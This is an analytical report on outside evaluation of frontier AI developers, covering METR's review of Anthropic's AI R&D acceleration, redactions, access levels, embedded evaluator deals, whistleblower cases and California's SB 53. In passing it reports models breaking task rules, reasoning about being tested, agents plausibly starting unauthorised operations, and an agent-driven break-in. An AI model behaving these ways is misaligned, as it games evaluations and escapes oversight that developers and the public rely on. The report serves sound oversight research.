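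Disclosure can reassure people more than it should. A long system card may make a model look better tested than it was, and readers may take a reviewer's name on a report as a sign of approval. Silence can also mislead, since people who hear nothing about a danger may assume there isn't one. A reviewer can reduce the problem by telling readers what is missing. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted versions of Anthropic's report, so it could comment on what Anthropic had removed.

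### What to report about internal use

The public knows least about how developers use their own models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed measurements for one important use, automating AI research and development. The measurements are meant to show how much of this work AI does, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and whether human oversight can keep pace. The paper noted that companies might share some of the measurements only with auditors or governments.

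One of their measures is the capital share of research spending, which is the part spent on things such as computing rather than on people. If a company spends $3 billion on computing for research and $1 billion on researchers, the share is 75%. A rise could mean that machines are taking over work from people, or that the company is running larger experiments or paying more for its chips, so the figure is hard to interpret by itself. But rivals would learn very little about methods from it, so there is a good case for publishing it.

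Other facts about internal use call for different audiences:

- **Permissions.** The public could learn in general terms whether an internal model can change the company's code or run programs without a person's approval. An exact list of the systems it can reach would help an intruder, so only reviewers should see that.
- **Abilities.** A government may need to know about a dangerous skill before release, as Stix and colleagues recommended. The public can usually wait for the details until there is some protection against misuse.
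- **Research tasks.** A breakdown of which tasks AI does best would show rivals where to start. Reviewers could read it and publish a total.
- **Incidents.** The number and seriousness of cases in which a model got around its restrictions would cost the company little except reputation. Other developers need the technical details quickly, in case their own systems have the same fault.

Companies would find some of this uncomfortable to report. They should also publish the number of runs they checked, because a count of incidents means little without it.

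### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside study of automated research so far. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from the company's own use of AI, and whether anything would soon slow it down.

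thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of its access. It saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents, and it held about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers met METR's staff often to discuss the data. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a small number of cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

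METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and wrote that it would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

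METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace went from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2.

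Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for themselves. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that in informal polls, users of the strongest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

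The main estimate could be too high or too low. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's earlier growth may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated how much models improved in practice. Members of METR's team disagreed about parts of the evidence. The team found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

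### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much about the possible bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had redacted material, and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

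Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought Anthropic had made the right decision. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

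METR wrote that readers can't judge the evidence for themselves, compare it with evidence from elsewhere or reach their own conclusions. It said the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal, given how much is at stake.

### How good were the reasons?

Even with these redactions, the public learned something new from the study. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR also found that the public version of the August risk report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers could not have known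 this from Anthropic's report alone, so the case supports the argument that outsiders can correct a company's account even if only a few of them see the evidence.

Anthropic had already disclosed part of the trend in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, which reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because METR included newer, unreleased models, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

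On 10 November, five days after METR's report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for AI doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. METR's report may have had little influence on the announcement, since an earlier version of the prospectus had warned that Anthropic might soon meet the threshold, and the company had legal reasons to keep investors informed. The report did give readers an independent estimate to compare with Anthropic's own.

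McCandlish's argument about rivals is serious here, because METR was studying what makes AI research faster, and rivals could use detailed evidence about that almost as instructions. Bostrom's analysis would favour keeping it private. Companies have been more open when the subject was safety. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger that AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions.

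But the same redactions also protected Anthropic's business two weeks before its shares began trading. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped rivals, and McCandlish gave both reasons without separating them. Both are reasons not to publish the full report, but neither is a good reason to withhold it from a government body or a second team of reviewers that can protect it. thezvi suggests Congress should obtain it, by subpoena if necessary.

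thezvi also takes METR to be implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public version. METR's own wording is more cautious. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to put it together. Readers therefore shouldn't assume that the missing pages are more alarming, or less. Evidence that divides the experts who have seen it is also the kind for which a second opinion would be most useful.

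The redactions most limit what readers can check about future progress. METR's chart shows that scores, including those of unreleased models, rose faster, but readers can't check most of the evidence on whether the pace will keep rising. This matters a great deal to anyone planning a response. If the pace stays at double the old rate, six years' worth of progress at the old rate will take three years. If it doubles again after the first year, the same progress will take two.

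McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions. If its main concern is that other developers would speed up, it could promise to publish the evidence once they are using the same methods. Keeping that promise would help show that the redactions were not made only for commercial advantage.

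## How outside evaluators examine a private developer

METR could correct Anthropic's account of its automated research only because Anthropic had shown it data that the public could not see. Private evaluators generally have no legal right to such data, so they have to negotiate a review with the developer. The developer can refuse, and the agreed terms limit what the evaluator can find out and what it can tell others.

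### From contract to publication

The evaluator and the developer first agree on what to examine, which may be one model's ability to do a dangerous task, a risk report the developer has written, or the way a whole company uses AI. A narrow question takes less time to answer. But a developer that chooses the question can keep the evaluator away from its weakest area without refusing any requests.

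They then sign a contract covering confidentiality, security, publication and disputes. In its pilot at OpenAI, for instance, Transluce first takes a disagreement to its contact at the company. If that fails, it can go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for security problems and conflicts of interest.

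Next, the developer provides access. For a finished model, this can be as simple as an account through which the evaluator's software sends questions. METR got more access when it reviewed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It could use the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, read the model's raw chains of thought, and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Embedded evaluators get access in the developer's offices, on its computers.

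The evaluator then runs its own tests or checks the developer's. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR treated solutions that broke the rules of a task:

| Treatment of rule-breaking solutions | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
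|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, partly because of the long-term trend in AI and partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An outside review can therefore depend on the developer's own data even when the evaluator runs independent tests.

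Evaluators can fill some of the gaps in their information with interviews and documents. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. The existing documents are especially useful because they weren't written to impress a reviewer.

Anthropic gave METR (2026) an unredacted version of its February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then sent a revised version in March. METR reviewed both versions and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences. It also published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February assessment of automated research. Publishing both reviews lets readers see whether the reviewer softened its criticism and what the developer changed before the second review.

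The developer may then ask for redactions. Even if a report has none, the company can have left out a lot of evidence when it wrote the first version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's argument relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that its report only summarised, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out the details.

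Finally, the evaluator publishes its findings. A good report also lists what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, since readers could otherwise assume that whatever it couldn't examine is safe. Transluce has promised to publish which of its requests for further access OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three main levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send a model inputs and study its outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also inspect and change the model's weights and follow the calculations inside it. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made and uses the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test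 results.

Black-box tests are good at showing that a model can do something, because one success is enough, but much worse at showing that it never will. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each test, the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 tests, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, so after 10,000 clean tests an evaluator can be 95% confident that the misbehavior rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A product that answers 100 million questions a day could still fail up to about 30,000 times a day.

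Even this limit applies only if the tests resemble real use and the model behaves the same way in both. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a lot about its test environment, so the second condition is doubtful for recent models.

White-box access lets an evaluator search for failures more efficiently by calculating, instead of guessing, which small changes to an input would most affect the output. The evaluator can also train the model a little further to see whether its refusals were hiding a dangerous skill, or look inside the network for signs that the model treats tests differently from ordinary work. Casper and colleagues point out that developers can allow these methods without handing over the weights, for example by letting evaluators run them on the company's own machines. But researchers can't yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal activity, so finding nothing suspicious is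 weak evidence of safety.

Some questions are about events that happened before the evaluator arrived. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four areas it will study at OpenAI, all to do with whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Each calls for somewhat different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did training encourage such behaviour? | Training data, records of rewards, and several checkpoints |
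| Can tests bring it out? | The model itself, preferably without its safeguards |
| Has it happened during internal use? | Records of what the model did for staff, and alerts from monitoring |
| Would the model's reasoning reveal it? | Raw chains of thought, and tests of the monitoring |

Someone with only black-box access to a finished model could work on the second question but would have little evidence about the others.

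Training records also help evaluators judge whether a model's behaviour has really improved. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had found and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's undesirable behaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have become harder to catch instead of improving. METR wrote that a traditional test before release cannot show which of these happened, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

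Staff can explain what the records leave out, such as why someone dropped a test or dismissed an alert. They can also be mistaken, or careful about what they say while a manager is listening, so METR wants to interview them in private, and an evaluator should compare their accounts with the records wherever it can.

More access helps only if the evaluator has time to use it. Three outside researchers investigated the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in. They had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If they had divided the agents' 70,000 messages among themselves, each would have had to read about eight a minute for six eight-hour days. They instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt,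 one of the three, later wrote that these analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### How the arrangements compare

In 2026 evaluators moved from testing single models toward longer work inside companies. The terms still differ a great deal:

| Review | Access and length | Developer's control over publication | Published or planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Finished model, with and without safeguards; raw reasoning; written answers | OpenAI had to approve the text | Test results and conclusions |
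| METR at four companies, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Strongest internal models; raw reasoning; internal information | A company could leave silently or redact non-public information, but had no right to approve the final report | One public report on all four |
| METR on Anthropic's automated research, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews; 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information | A study without much of its best evidence, and a review of Anthropic's risk report |
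| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Evaluator needs approval to publish | A pilot review of an earlier risk report; a second review under way |
| Anthropic's second tier | More information | Redactions only, which the evaluator can challenge in public | Depends on the evaluator |
| Anthropic's third tier, METR, from October 2026 | Roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams; six people | Narrow redactions only, which METR can challenge in public | Risk assessments |
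| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and training data; six people for four months | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | METR sets its own priorities within access that OpenAI agrees to | Assessment of alignment, and probably one of monitoring |
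| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, internal tests and transcripts; six weeks from early December | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | One report |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Some findings as the work goes on |

The four-company pilot was an important change because the companies could not veto the final report. METR first wrote separate private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could use. METR then wrote the public report and sent it to them a week before publication, for information only. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them hard to stop.

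Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also have left the pilot without METR telling anyone. This probably made it easier for companies to join, but it means readers can infer less from the result. Suppose eight companies join such a pilot and the two with the worst problems leave. The report would then describe six fairly careful companies, and readers would not know that two had left.

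METR was unusually open about its other compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It did not push back on many of them, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and these compromises don't show that they are wrong. However, the report doesn't identify which of the four companies is the most careless.

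### Two pledges and two sets of terms

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan. Anthropic committed to that step on its own. The same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access like an employee's.

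Both companies then negotiated over the details. Reuters reported in October that the companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible in later talks, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on similar risks. The METR employees do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for other developers, but that, with internal approval,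 it will generally try to share design details that are important to an assessment.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, without revealing what was redacted. These terms are clearly better for readers than those of METR's earlier study, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. No assessment has been published under the new terms yet, so nobody knows how the two sides will handle a serious disagreement.

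OpenAI announced its four agreements a month later and linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement it had signed in September. The four agreements are narrower than Altman's pledge. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research may interview, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had proposed that evaluators ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

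Interviews are the most contested part of an outside evaluation. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of NPR's reporting, says that evaluators may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, must involve management before talking to anyone else, and can't read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that talking freely with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots.

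Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored a warning, but there is no written record of it. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the warning. The rule prevents one person's mistake from becoming an official finding, but it also gives OpenAI a good deal of power over the kind of information that companies are least likely to write down.

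Tomek Korbak, a former OpenAI employee who was the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, wrote that the programme contradicts Altman's pledge and treats evaluators as contractors hired for particular tasks. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms and objects that OpenAI can give each evaluator different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, but the announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators support its main points about access.

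OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. These are reasonable arguments for starting with a pilot, but they don't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised, particularly as Anthropic had already agreed on broader terms with METR, one of OpenAI's evaluators.

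In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and the subjects they will study, since no one forced OpenAI to do any of this. But he says the agreements don't meet Altman's commitment, and he hopes the pilot will lead to something broader. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, although they have not settled the details.

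The agreements also have some strengths. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo Research to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Four organisations are also likely to notice more than one would, if only because they study different things.

### What outsiders can add

Developers employ many safety researchers, who know the models better than outside evaluators do. The usual argument for outside review is that insiders share assumptions and may overlook the same problems. In November 2025, OpenAI gave protection against blind spots as a reason for outside testing.

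Outside evaluators have found weaknesses and errors that developers missed. According to METR, one of its employees spent three weeks inside Anthropic and discovered several new weaknesses in the company's monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic had invited the test and could use the results. METR and Redwood Research also corrected OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI had a strong incentive to understand what had happened.

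Insiders also have a conflict of interest. They may own shares in the company, and their colleagues may have spent a year working on the model being tested. Even an honest insider who wants the model to pass can find a reason to run one more test or to treat a bad result as a fluke. An outsider with no stake in the release is less tempted to do so.

Review can also help a careful company prove that it is careful, since any developer can claim to have excellent safeguards. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Carmakers take part voluntarily because a good rating is worth having. But an evaluator can't buy a model that a company keeps for itself, whereas Euro NCAP can buy a car and crash it. Car buyers also worry about their own safety, while many of the risks from AI fall on people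 who are not the developer's customers.

### Leaks, delay and false assurance

Every outsider with access is another person who might leak a secret or lose a password. Developers worry especially about evaluators who work with several rivals, as METR does. METR's six people at Anthropic work apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's information. This separation reduces the risk of leaks but leaves fewer people who can check the team's reasoning. Attackers have already stolen an access key from METR, so the worry is reasonable. The risk justifies strict security more than it justifies keeping evaluators out, because a developer already trusts many of its own employees with the same information.

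Reviews mainly cause delays when they take place just before a release. If an evaluator needs 20 business days, a developer that waits for the results delays its release by about a month. The developer can avoid much of this delay by inviting evaluators earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for release. Embedded evaluators can also work continuously, without holding up a release.

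But a review that causes no delays may also come too late to prevent problems. Anthropic's models kept improving during METR's 11-week study of the company. After its four-company pilot, METR expected its conclusion about unauthorised AI operations to be out of date within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

A more serious objection is that a weak review can be worse than none if it falsely reassures people. METR began as part of a non-profit called ARC, which tested an early version of GPT-4, as OpenAI described when it released the model. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, ARC would have needed to test the final version and do its own additional training before it could reliably judge GPT-4's risky abilities. METR later had to explain that its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic had consisted of informal trials, because some people had assumed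 that it was officially overseeing the companies and would raise the alarm if it found anything really worrying.

METR now includes such warnings in its reports. It wrote that readers should not treat its review of GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. The arrangement worked that time, but an informal understanding is most likely to fail when a finding could stop a profitable release, which is also when the public would most need it to hold.

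### Too few people

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects reactions from the security industry. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to find real problems only in the areas they had time to reach.

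Krell is right that six people can't examine everything, but they can still be useful. One METR employee found several weaknesses in three weeks. However, readers may mistake a few well-chosen checks for an evaluation of the whole company.

Evaluators also have far less money than the companies they review. In 2024 donors working through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme, committed about $17 million to METR. Anthropic spent that much on compute roughly every eight hours in the first half of 2026. An evaluator doesn't need to match that spending, because it can use the developer's chips. But it must hire people who could earn far more at the companies they examine, and some of them may hope to work there later. OpenAI says its rules for embedded evaluators include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

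### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should own no shares in a company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard well, since it accepts no payment for its evaluations or risk assessments. Transluce is also taking no payment for its pilot at OpenAI.

Operational independence is harder to achieve. METR accepts access and free use of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and uses them for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. It lists 15 evaluations of models between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three were of Chinese models that anyone could download. If a leading American developer stopped cooperating, METR could still test its public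 products but would lose access to its unreleased ones. A reader of METR's four-company report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Public pledges have changed this balance a little, because a company that breaks off a review now has to explain why.

Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic has chosen Accenture as an evaluator, but Accenture also helps its own clients adopt Claude. Goodfire offers OpenAI a platform for examining and improving its models, and Mowshowitz thinks their arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but an evaluator that might later be for sale has some reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.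 Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI to stress-test methods meant to stop models from scheming. That experience makes it a better evaluator but also a less detached one, because some of its new work may involve techniques it has already helped to study.

Financial auditing shows how such ties can cause trouble. Companies have long paid the accountants who check their books. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work, mostly consulting. Andersen approved accounts that hid huge debts, and Enron collapsed the following year. In 2002 the United States barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, made a committee of the board responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public body to inspect auditors. No such body inspects AI evaluators, and an AI developer's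 managers can still choose its evaluators and buy other services from them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives stronger evidence that these rules matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that under this system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, while independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, rechecked some of their measurements, and later tied their pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the factories in the group reduced their pollution.

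The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. A chimney is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about what an AI model might do. Still, AI companies could adopt the same basic arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. Random assignment might be impractical while so few organisations can do the work, but an independent body could choose among them, and a second team could recheck part of each review.

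Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds. Even that power may not be enough if nobody uses it in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its examiners had 31 unresolved warnings on file, about three times as many as at similar banks.

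## What employees and the law can bring into the open

Outside evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. Employees have often seen much more and can disclose it without the company's consent, and courts and regulators can order a company to hand over information it would rather keep private. But employees who speak out can lose their jobs or savings, and the laws written for frontier AI are weakest on models used only inside the company.

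### The price of speaking

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made this promise. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned because he lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems became more powerful. He gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman said he was embarrassed by the agreements and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat gave people who had signed good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI then released former staff from the promise, except where it bound both sides.

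That June, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". Sherry lists their four demands in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. The employees wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, support open criticism that protects trade secrets, and promise not to retaliate against people who went public after official channels had failed them.

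The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. California's Labor Code, for example, protects employees who report suspected legal violations to a public body. In 2024 hardly any laws governed how developers tested their models, so an employee who thought a test was reckless often had no violation to report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, the employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has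 to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

The protection is also limited to employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem has to rely on the older law, although SB 53 creates new violations for that engineer to report. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before passing it. The act protects reports only to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, and not to journalists or outside evaluators.

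European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They also protect contractors and, in some cases, people who go public, for instance when a regulator has failed to act. The EU's AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025. However, most staff at the leading developers work in the United States.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

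Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the contact for the outside investigators. All three said the stated reasons for their firing were pretexts, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carries NPR's report.

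Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak said he was told the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but was given no examples and nothing in writing. Wang said the company fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove that access afterwards.

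OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it would not discuss individual cases further. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

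That last remark suggests that contact with evaluators was at least part of the complaint, which fits what Balesni and Korbak said they were told. It doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong, because a researcher can tell an evaluator more than the rules allow, and a company has to be able to act on that. But outsiders have no document that would let them judge who is right, and the case may frighten other staff either way. If it does, they would also tell OpenAI's new outside evaluators less.

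Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but METR was among the evaluators that OpenAI announced in November.

OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, and that he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

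SB 53 might not help the three people dismissed in 2026. Their jobs could make them covered employees, but Balesni's and Korbak's public accounts describe conversations with outside researchers, which the act doesn't protect. They would have a stronger claim if they had also reported a serious danger to a manager with authority to investigate it. If they could then show that the report had contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would carry the heavier burden of proof.

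### What California requires

SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶, is well above this threshold, and the Swiss model Apertus is far below it. The law places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

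A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

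SB 53 does not require a release report for a model that only the company, its evaluators and its development partners may use. But the framework a company must publish has to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" internally, and how it handles the danger of a model getting around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

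The act exempts these summaries from California's public records law, so only the office and a few other officials can see them. The developer need not send the full assessments, and it may choose a different "reasonable schedule". If it makes no assessment in a given quarter, it has nothing to summarise, and failing to make one breaks the law only if its own framework promised it. A developer with a vague framework therefore takes on fewer duties than one with a precise framework.

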